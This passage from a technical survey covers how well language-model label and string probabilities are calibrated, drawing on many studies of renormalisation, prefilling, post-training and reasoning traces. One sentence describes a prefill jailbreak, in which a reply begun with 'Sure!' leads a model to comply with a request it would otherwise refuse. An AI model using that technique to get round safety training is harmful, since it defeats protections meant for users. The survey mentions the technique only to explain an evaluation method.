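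The raw probabilities of the labels sometimes sum to nearly zero, for instance when the prompt doesn't list the options. If they sum to 0.001, every label is very improbable, and Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that language models are generally poorly calibrated for very improbable tokens. An evaluator who publishes label probabilities should therefore publish the raw totals too.

Some evaluators don't know the raw score of every label. Many interfaces return only the 20 most probable next tokens, and *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) renormalises over the valid options using these. When options are missing from the 20, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses language models to simulate survey answers, gives each missing option a provisional value based on the probability left over, and then renormalises. If none of the options appears, it gives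 them all the same probability, so the probabilities still sum to one but contain no information from the model about which option is more likely. Renormalising also works when a model writes out probabilities that don't sum to one, as in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026).

When labels have several tokens, their final probabilities depend on when the evaluator normalizes. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges labels in a tree because names such as card_arrived and card_declined begin with the same tokens. Suppose a bank uses these two labels and a third, refund. The model gives "card" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "refund" 0.2. After "card", it gives "_arrived" and "_declined" 0.2 each, and the remaining probability goes to other continuations. The probabilities of the full labels are therefore 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20,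 and dividing each by their total of 0.40 gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

If the evaluator instead renormalises at every branch of the tree, "card" rises to 0.71 and "refund" to 0.29 at the first step. The two card labels then split the 0.71 equally, with 0.36 each, so refund goes from the most probable label to the least probable. Both sets of numbers sum to one, but only dividing at the end gives the conditional probability defined above.

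### Why a total of one is not enough

Dividing any list of positive numbers by its total makes the list sum to one, so a sum of one is not evidence of calibration. For example, the softmax over a set of labels sums to one at every temperature, but the probabilities change with the temperature, so the probabilities at different temperatures can't all match the same frequencies.

Giovannotti and Gammerman measured the effect of renormalisation with Llama 2 7B on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the full vocabulary with the same probabilities renormalised over the two words. When they scored each word with its preceding space, the renormalised probabilities had the lower ECE, but only at a temperature of about 33, which pulls the two probabilities very close together. Without the space, renormalisation also helped, and its ECE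 was lowest at a fairly low temperature, while the full-vocabulary probabilities had a high ECE at every temperature.

A model can also be designed so that its label probabilities sum to one. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested typed decision models, which take a question and a list of options and divide all the probability among those options, leaving none for other text. The developers of one such model, Jev, name calibration as a training goal. Brom used voice-assistant requests in many languages and chose a confidence threshold on the English ones, above which at least 95% of Jev's answers should be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales. Brom points out that a proper scoring rule encourages calibrated probabilities during training but doesn't guarantee calibration on new data.

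Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers give exactly 1.00 to one option. These probabilities sum to one, but temperature scaling can't change them, because the other options have a probability of zero. If such an answer is wrong, its log score is infinite.

Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the problem of missing wordings by assigning every possible text to a class and adding up the probabilities within each class. The class probabilities then sum to one without rescaling. These probabilities were reliably calibrated for base models that answered in a word or a sentence, but not for post-trained models.

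Renormalisation can damage calibration. In the earlier example, label A had a score of 0.9 and label B had a constant score of 0.5, which was calibrated but uninformative. Dividing both scores by their total of 1.4 lowers A's to 0.64, although A is right on 90% of these questions. This can happen whenever an evaluator recalibrates each label separately and then renormalises. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, includes this common procedure but warns that it may distort the relative probabilities.

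Arad and Rosset compared this procedure with seven alternatives, including leaving the probabilities unchanged, on seven text and image datasets. They fitted each label with isotonic regression, a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, and then divided by the total. The procedure's average rank was better than that of the unchanged probabilities on all seven datasets for classwise ECE, but worse on five of them for the log score. The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily, which may explain part of the difference. Arad and Rosset blame methods that fit each label without accounting for the later normalisation, and they propose versions that account for it during fitting.

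A fixed total also sets a minimum for confidence. If K probabilities sum to one, the largest can't be below their average, 1/K. With four options, the top label always has at least 0.25. If a model gets only 10% of a set of four-option questions right, perhaps because they are built around popular misconceptions, its average confidence is too high by at least 0.15. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because calibrated probabilities would have to rank a different label first for some of the questions.

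Jev's interface hides the floor by reporting a rescaled confidence:

c′ = (K × c − 1) / (K − 1)

where c is the probability of the top label. With four options, this turns 0.25 into 0 and 0.70 into 0.60. Brom proves that, for a fixed number of options, every threshold on c has a matching threshold on c′ that accepts the same answers. But c′ is no longer the probability of being right. A reported 0.60 stands for a probability of 0.80 with two options and 0.68 with five, so an evaluator has to undo the rescaling before measuring calibration.

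### When the labels need no fixed total

An evaluator who only wants to know whether an answer is correct needs one probability. If the chance that it is correct is 0.7, the chance that it is wrong is 0.3, so the two sum to one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats the calibration of the top label as a problem with two outcomes like this. Giving everything a score of 1 doesn't work here, because "wrong" then has a probability of 0 and the first mistake has an infinite log score. Since the probability of being correct is enough, calibration doesn't require a set of labels, and free text can in principle be calibrated too.

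A single label's probability doesn't show how the rest is divided among the other labels. Suppose a bank's program is 80% sure that a customer is asking about a late card. If the other 20% all belongs to "stolen card", the bank may want to block the card while it checks. If most of it belongs to "change of address", there is no hurry. The program's confidence is 0.8 in both cases, so the bank needs the full vector of probabilities to tell them apart.

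When a question can have several correct labels, each label needs a separate probability. For example, a message might express joy with probability 0.9 and surprise with probability 0.8. The total of 1.7 is right because it is the expected number of correct labels. Renormalising would remove the information about how many labels apply and give 0.53 and 0.47, which look like uncertainty about which of the two emotions the message expresses.

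Language models have trouble with questions that have several correct labels because the softmax makes the labels share a total probability of one. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, explain that a model with 60% confidence in one label has only 40% left to divide among the others, even if several of them are likely to be correct too. They gave Llama 3 models ten solved examples and asked them to list all the labels that applied to a text. The larger and post-trained models usually put nearly all their probability on one label at a time. On a set of tweets labeled with emotions, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next one listed in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities at the first step were therefore a poor guide to the rest of the list.

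Ma and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with the share of human annotators who chose each of seven groups of emotions. They scored each label as 1 if Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote it and 0 if it did not, and the differences between these scores and the human shares added up to 1.31 per text. With a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the total fell to 0.71. The activations thus contained information about the individual labels that was missing from the model's written list.

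Separate probabilities don't show which labels occur together. If joy and surprise each have a probability of 0.5, messages may always express both or neither, or they may always express exactly one. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator must ask for the probability of each combination of labels. The combinations exclude one another and cover every case, so their probabilities must again sum to one.

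## Do label probabilities match the answers that a model writes?

Label scoring returns a probability for every label, usually at the first token of the model's reply, even when the model is about to write something else. The strongest objection is therefore that it can measure a choice the model never makes in use. Suppose a chatbot receives a survey question with options A and B, and its reply would begin with "I can't" with probability 0.5, "A" with probability 0.35 and "B" with probability 0.15. Renormalising over the two labels gives A a probability of 0.70, although the chatbot would choose A in only 35% of its replies and decline to answer in half of them.

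A letter at the start of a reply isn't always an answer either. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article.

If a model gives the label C a probability of 0.7 but answers A in its reply, 0.7 is not its confidence in the answer that the user reads. It could still be a calibrated confidence in C, because calibration is measured against the answer key, not the reply. A model can therefore have either fault, miscalibration or a mismatch between labels and text, without the other.

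### Two studies from 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable label differs from the answer it writes. They tested six post-trained models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used questions from MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys.

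To compare the labels with the written answers, the researchers had to identify the chosen option in replies written in many styles. They sorted 2,070 survey replies by hand into the answer options, including refusals, and trained a language model on most of them to do the same. On the remaining replies, this classifier was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the first-token answer differed from the written answer on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 35.3% for the 13B model and 13.2% for the 70B model. The rates for the Mistral models and Mixtral were between 9.0% and 15.1%. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when graded on its text and 34.9% when graded on its first token, so label scoring underestimated its ability. Its mismatch rate reached 66.2% on the survey questions.

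Refusals caused much of the disagreement on the survey. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the questions, even though the label scores included "Refused" as an option. On MMLU, it refused every question in the moral scenarios subject, so it failed that subject when judged by its text, while label scoring still recorded answers. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on the survey for five of the six models. An instruction with a sample question and the line "Answer: C" usually increased it. With that template, the label scores of Llama 2 70B largely reflected the letter in the example. C was the most likely first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

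Wang, Ma and colleagues also gave the six models each survey question ten times, with the options in different orders. For five of the models, written answers changed less than answers taken from label probabilities. Refusals may explain part of this difference, since a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent.

Their follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), makes that explanation less likely to be complete, because it used MMLU, where refusals are rarer. They introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured consistency by entropy, which is zero when a model gives the same answer every time. With the options reordered, Llama 2 7B had an entropy of 1.04 for its labels and 0.68 for its text. Mistral 7B, whose labels and text disagreed on only 10.2% of questions, had an entropy of 0.52 for both.

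Gemma 7B had the most mismatches, at 56.8%. It scored 30.2% when judged by its first token and 50.8% when judged by its text. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading the third token instead made its label answers slightly more consistent, but still less consistent than its text answers. Correcting for letter bias didn't close the gap either.

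### Asking for a letter and starting the reply

These studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, but later ones also often begin with something other than a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks and tried two remedies. One was an added instruction to answer only with an option. The other was prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply, here "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and reads the probabilities of the letters after it. The table gives their MMLU results for four of the models, in percent:

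| Model | First token is a letter | The same, with prefilling | Accuracy by label scores | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

Prefilling raised MMLU accuracy for all eight models, whereas the instruction lowered it for four of them. Prefilling also usually improved calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it reduced a variant of ECE from 0.206 to 0.129.

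Even after the prefix, Phi-4 gave the highest probability to a token that wasn't a letter on more than half of the questions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which asked models to pick a number from a range, reports a more extreme case. With a prefilled reply, Mistral 7B Instruct gave the valid numbers a combined probability below 0.0001 for every range tested.

Prefilling also changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks on safety training, in which a reply that already begins with "Sure!" leads a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prefix could similarly turn a refusal to answer a survey question into an answer letter. The prefix also makes the model answer before it has written any reasoning. The label probabilities may then match the text that follows the prefix, but they don't show what the model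 would have written without it.

### When the model answers a different question

Label scores can also go wrong when the prompt contains more than one instruction. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how many of 100 people would answer a multiple-choice question about a passage correctly after reading only a short note about it. Each prompt contained the note and the question, which ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model then had to choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as its forecast.

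Three Qwen3 models usually answered the quoted question first. On at least 95% of the test items, their most probable first token was one of the letters A to D. For the 4B model, the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Renormalising their probabilities still produced a forecast for every item. The AUROC of these forecasts averaged 0.49 across the three models, no better than chance.

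Guo, Zhang and colleagues then prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". For all nine models they tested this way, the median total probability of the five numbers rose from below one half to above it. The average AUROC of the Qwen3 forecasts rose to 0.62, and their Brier score improved from 0.47 to 0.254. The forecasts now carried some information about which answers would be right, but they were still poor as probabilities, since always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.250.

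Label scores can be useful even when the labels' total probability is low. In another test, the Qwen3 models had to judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were true, and a widely used software library took the raw probability of the word "True" as the confidence. The models were most likely to write an option label at that position, so "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. The raw probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.47, but renormalising over "True" and "False" at the same position raised it to 0.86.

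Renormalised scores were informative in one task and worthless in the other, although the labels had almost no probability in either. A low total probability for the labels suggests that something may be wrong, but an evaluator can tell whether the scores are still useful only by comparing them with the correct answers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the most probable token and letting the model continue from the scored position, to see which question it is answering. Their method needs the probabilities of specific tokens, so they couldn't apply it to models available only through a restricted interface.

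### What post-training does to label probabilities

A model that starts its reply with a letter can still give that letter the wrong probability, but early evidence on base models was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) scored lettered options with four Anthropic base models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on MMLU, all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, and several harder sets. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with solved examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

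Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people prefer. Its label probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but temperature scaling with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause calibration problems that temperature scaling could not fix.

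The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that post-training also made calibration much worse on part of MMLU. Its comparison covered the probabilities of all four options, including those that the model didn't choose. On the multiple-choice sections of the exams that OpenAI tested, the model was about equally accurate on average before and after post-training, so post-training can damage calibration without making a model less accurate. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's probabilities too.

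The training objective offers an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model, which learns by minimising the log score of the next token, has a reason to be calibrated. If its answers were right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence, lowering the confidence would improve the score, and training should find such an easy improvement. A reward for correct answers works differently. Suppose A is correct with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the model answers A with probability p. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

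0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

This is largest at p = 1, so a model that always answers A gets more reward on average than one that answers A 60% of the time.

Later experiments mostly fit this account. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence on a test of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started from a Qwen3-4B model already trained by reinforcement learning. Further training on correct example answers lowered its ECE to 0.034, while further reinforcement learning on the same data left it at 0.135. Nakkiran and colleagues, who estimated confidence by sampling, also found that a Mistral model trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than one trained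 only on example answers.

But training on examples doesn't always preserve calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses, worsens calibration by itself. The two papers may disagree because *Know When You're Wrong* trained its model on the same seven tasks it used for testing. Reinforcement learning doesn't always worsen calibration either. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and calibration improved on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Calibration seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

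The chat format also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

Post-training also makes models put most of their probability on one way to begin a reply, even though the opening can have little effect on whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested the post-trained Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics problems. The model gave its top-ranked first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth-ranked token about 3 × 10⁻⁷. When the researchers forced it to start with a less probable token, it solved the problems almost as often.

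### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a passage of step-by-step working, before they answer. The probability that such a model ends up with label A is then an average over all the traces it might write:

P(A | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(A | question, trace).

An evaluator who lets the model write one trace and then reads the label probabilities sees only the last factor, for that one trace. Suppose 60% of traces lead to A with probability 0.99, and the other 40% give A only 0.01 and B 0.99. The overall probability of A is

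0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

After any single trace, however, one of the two labels has a probability of 0.99. The evaluator sees near certainty every time, although another run could easily give the opposite answer with the same probability.

This can ruin calibration. Suppose A is correct on 60% of many questions like this one, and the trace that the model happens to write is unrelated to which label is correct. The average over traces always favours A, with a confidence of 0.598, and is right 60% of the time, so it is almost perfectly calibrated. A reading after one trace favours A 60% of the time and B 40%, with a confidence of 0.99, but is right on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of questions.

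Label probabilities read before any reasoning give the probability that the model would answer A immediately. This may differ from the average over reasoning traces, because reasoning may change the answer. To calculate that average exactly, the evaluator would have to add up the contributions of every possible trace, and there are too many to list.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct answers with answers after reasoning for seven models on MMLU. They read the probability of the letter that the model actually wrote, so a mismatch between labels and text couldn't affect the results. The table shows ECE for all questions, and for those on which a model chose the same option both ways:

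| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
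| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Reasoning made every model more confident, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. For the two OpenAI models, ECE over all questions still improved. But on questions where the chosen option, and therefore accuracy, stayed the same, the extra confidence raised ECE for all seven models.

In one example, the model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrongly reasoned that all four were symptoms but still chose the correct option. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

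The likely cause is that the model predicts its answer from the text it has just written, including its own argument for that answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this by asking models that process both images and text to reason about the same problem and answer it again, with all the earlier reasoning and answers still in view. The first answer had meaningful uncertainty, but after one more round, its probability was already close to 1.

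The probability after one trace can still be informative. Fu and colleagues also describe a wrong answer that followed coherent but mistaken reasoning and had a probability of 94%, while answers after correct reasoning usually had more than 99%. But agreement between traces is a better guide. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report results for nine reasoning models that wrote free-text answers. The average ECE was 0.296 for the answer's token probabilities after one trace and 0.090 for the share of 100 other traces that reached the same answer.

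### What label scoring still measures

A defender of label scoring can reply that it was never meant to predict what a chatbot writes. It suits base models, which often don't answer questions in a gradable form. Wang, Hu and colleagues prefer written answers for post-trained models but accept that ranking the options was appropriate for base models such as GPT-3. Kadavath and colleagues also show that a base model's label probabilities can be well calibrated when the prompt lists the options.

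For a post-trained model, label scores show which option it favours if it has to choose at once. These scores can reveal knowledge even when the model would rarely start its reply with a letter. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B put a letter first for only 9.5% of questions, yet the most probable of the four letters was correct for 63.1% of all questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. For an evaluator testing whether a model has learned some facts, the opening words of its replies don't matter.

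The defence of label probabilities fails when evaluators want to know what users will see. A survey that used label scores to report the opinions of Llama 2 7B would assign it views on many questions that it refuses to answer. Evaluators also cannot apply a label probability to a written answer until they have checked, on a sample of questions, that the labels and the text usually agree.

Label probabilities can match a model's written answers and still be poorly calibrated. The two Mistral 7B models in the 2024 study wrote the option with the highest label probability on 85% to 90% of MMLU questions. Fu and colleagues took a Mistral 7B model's confidence directly from the letter it wrote, so the labels and text had to agree, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.31.

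## Can the probability of a generated answer replace a label probability?

Fu and colleagues could use the probability of the letter a model wrote as its confidence because the whole answer was one token. A freely written answer usually has several tokens. Some interfaces return the probability of each, and multiplying these gives the string probability of the answer without running the model again. This is the chance that the model writes exactly those words, but measuring calibration requires the chance that the answer is correct.

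### What a string probability measures

The probability of a generated answer depends on its wording as well as its meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.55, "It's Paris" with 0.25 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.15. The model answers Paris 95% of the time, but an evaluator who sees only one reply would read its confidence as 0.55, 0.25 or 0.15. Surface form competition affects candidate labels in the same way, but generated text has no list of labels over which to renormalise. To recover the 0.95, the evaluator has to group answers by meaning and add their probabilities, and then still check whether answers with a probability of 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

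The generated text may also match no label. If the voice assistant's model writes "set an alarm" instead of alarm_set, the evaluator has a probability for that string but not for any of the labels.

Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, as longer candidate labels do. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for both. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) used this mean as the confidence for answers of a phrase or a sentence.

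The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities isn't the probability of any event. Suppose a model chooses between two four-token answers. The first token decides which one it writes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other three tokens then follow with certainty. The string probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the geometric means are 0.88 and 0.80, which add up to 1.68 rather than 1. The means are higher because they include the three certain tokens. If the model is right on 60% of such questions when it gives the first answer, the string probability is calibrated and the geometric mean is too high by 0.28.

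A single score is also of little use for a paragraph, which may contain both true and false claims. Liu and colleagues used one language model to extract the claims and find the passage behind each. They took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in that passage as the confidence in the claim, and used GPT-4 to check the claim against Wikipedia. Each claim gets its own confidence score and correctness judgment, but both depend on how other models interpret the text.

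### Forty-one models on intent classification

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, used string probabilities in the voice-assistant setting. They tested 41 open-weight models from 15 families, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, on nine datasets in which every request has one correct intent. The prompts listed all valid labels and asked for only the label. The prompt for one dataset, on airline travel, also included five solved examples, so the researchers left that dataset out of their rankings.

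The models wrote free text on all nine datasets, using greedy decoding and at most 20 tokens. A program marked an answer correct if it exactly matched the correct label, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 had the best average score, 66.0%. Post-training raised the average score in all six directly comparable pairs of base and post-trained models. One small reasoning model scored zero on the voice-assistant requests because its reasoning trace used all 20 tokens before it reached an answer.

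Ganesh and colleagues measured calibration on only one of the nine datasets, MASSIVE, a collection of voice-assistant requests. Most of its 60 intent names are one or two words long, such as "alarm query". With such short labels, the models' text usually matched the label vocabulary, so the string probability could approximate confidence in a label. The other datasets have longer or more varied labels, and the models' text matched them less often.

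The researchers call even the MASSIVE scores an approximation. They didn't use constrained decoding, which forces a model to write a valid label, so a scored string might not be a label. The confidence was also the plain product of the token probabilities, so it depended on the label's length. They counted invalid outputs as wrong and didn't analyse them separately.

Ganesh and colleagues state that calibration requires probabilities that represent confidence in a label. The general definition of calibration requires only a confidence and an event, such as the generated text matching the correct label. Their ECE values are therefore meaningful, but they don't distinguish choosing the wrong intent from failing to write a valid label.

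Pythia-1.4B, a base model, had the lowest ECE on MASSIVE, 0.032. It was right on 3% of requests and gave its answers similarly low probabilities. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct had the highest, 0.768, and was right on 6.4%. Its accuracy averaged 0.8% over three other datasets, so it can't have exceeded 2.4% on any of them. One of the three has only seven intents, so guessing would score about 14% there. A score so far below chance suggests that the model mostly wrote text that wasn't a valid label. If so, its high probabilities on MASSIVE may be a poor measure of its confidence in any intent.

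The effect of post-training was mixed. ECE rose in five of the eight pairs and fell in three:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 |

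Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much clearer decline in calibration when they compared label probabilities on MMLU. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because string probabilities have an extra source of error. The base Llama 3.1 8B was right on 68.8% of requests, so overconfidence alone could give it an ECE of at most 0.312. Its ECE was 0.396, so it was underconfident on some answers. Multiplying several token probabilities tends to produce underconfidence, and post-training may reduce it by concentrating probability on one wording. A lower ECE after post-training could therefore reflect more uniform wording instead of confidence that better tracks which intents are right.

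### The same answer in a different context

A string has no single probability, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this matters. They asked five open post-trained models questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations:

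| Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", with the answer opening the reply | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question alone, with a reply that opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with a reply that opens with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The mean score for the same answers rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Average ECE hardly changed because the errors were in opposite directions. The mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. AUROC rose in every combination, so the original prompt also improved the ranking of right and wrong answers.

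Which kind of confidence looks better can therefore depend on the context. After the bare question, the ECEs of the token score and the stated confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the original prompt shifted this difference by almost as much, 0.287. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases in which the confidence intervals supported a winner in both contexts. The same number changed under AUROC. The shifts were at least as large in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and about half as large or slightly more in base models.

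Most of the change came from adding an instruction to give a short guess and nothing else, which shifted the difference in ECE by 0.175. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply shifted it by only 0.031. A likely reason is that a chat model answers in a full sentence unless told to be brief, so without the instruction it gives "Paris" alone a low probability even when its sentence would name Paris.

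The effect was usually smaller when the models chose among lettered options. ECE shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by as much as 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset. Part of the reduction probably comes from the test's design. The prompt that didn't ask for a confidence already told the model to give only a letter, so it differed less from the original prompt than a bare question does.

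Kim and Kang also require that the confidence score, the answer and the correctness label in such comparisons all refer to the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" when the correct answer is "Paris". An evaluator who looks up the probability of "Paris", finds 0.1 and pairs it with the label "wrong" will conclude that the model was cautious. But 0.1 is the probability of an answer the model didn't give, and its confidence in "Lyon" may have been 0.8.

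Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own can make a method look better than it is. When Kim and Kang did this, the mean score after the original prompt fell from 0.732 to 0.273, while AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer has a low probability when the model is more likely to generate something else, so its score partly indicates whether the model was right. This advantage disappears in real use, where the reference answer is not available.

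To decide whether to trust a model's own answer, they recommend reading the score after the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold or recalibration fitted in one context doesn't carry over to another, so a score should be published with its full prompt.

### Which tokens to count

When a model reasons before it answers, the evaluator must also choose which tokens to score. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the options on mathematical word problems, where a program can check the final number. They tested five models on three datasets and computed four scores for each reply. These were the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, taken over the whole reply, including the reasoning, and over the final answer alone. The table gives ECE for two of the models. The last column gives ECE for the arithmetic mean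 over the answer after recalibration by isotonic regression.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Whole reply, arithmetic | Whole reply, geometric | Answer, arithmetic | Answer, geometric | Answer, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.171 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.615 | 0.064 |
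| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.034 |

The arithmetic mean over the whole reply had a lower ECE than both answer-only scores in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the geometric mean over the whole reply did in 13. Answer-only scores are poorly calibrated because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. Qwen3-8B's answer-only ECE equals its error rate on every dataset in the table, as happens when a model gives every answer a confidence close to 1. The rest of the reply contains more information about whether the answer is correct. In Llama's replies to GSM8K, the average token probability tended to rise during correct solutions and fall during wrong ones.

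Still, the low ECE on the easier datasets is partly a coincidence. Llama's accuracy fell from 82.4% on GSM8K to 35.0% on GSMHard, but its average token probability over the whole reply seems to have stayed near 0.8, because most tokens in a fluent solution are easy to predict even when the solution is wrong. A score near 0.8 is close to Llama's accuracy on GSM8K but badly overconfident on GSMHard. The geometric mean did better on GSMHard for all five models because it gives more weight to the few improbable tokens, but its calibration errors there were still large.

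Isotonic regression on labelled data reduced the ECE of the answer's arithmetic mean in all 15 combinations, by between 38% and 96%, and about 50 labelled examples were enough for a substantial improvement. But it can't separate answers that have the same score, so if nearly every answer has a confidence close to 1, recalibration can do little more than replace that number with the model's overall accuracy.

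The corrections also did not transfer reliably. A correction fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K reduced Llama's ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, but one fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying a correction from Qwen3-4B to Llama on GSM8K raised ECE by 0.458. An evaluator therefore needs labelled answers from the same model to questions of similar difficulty.

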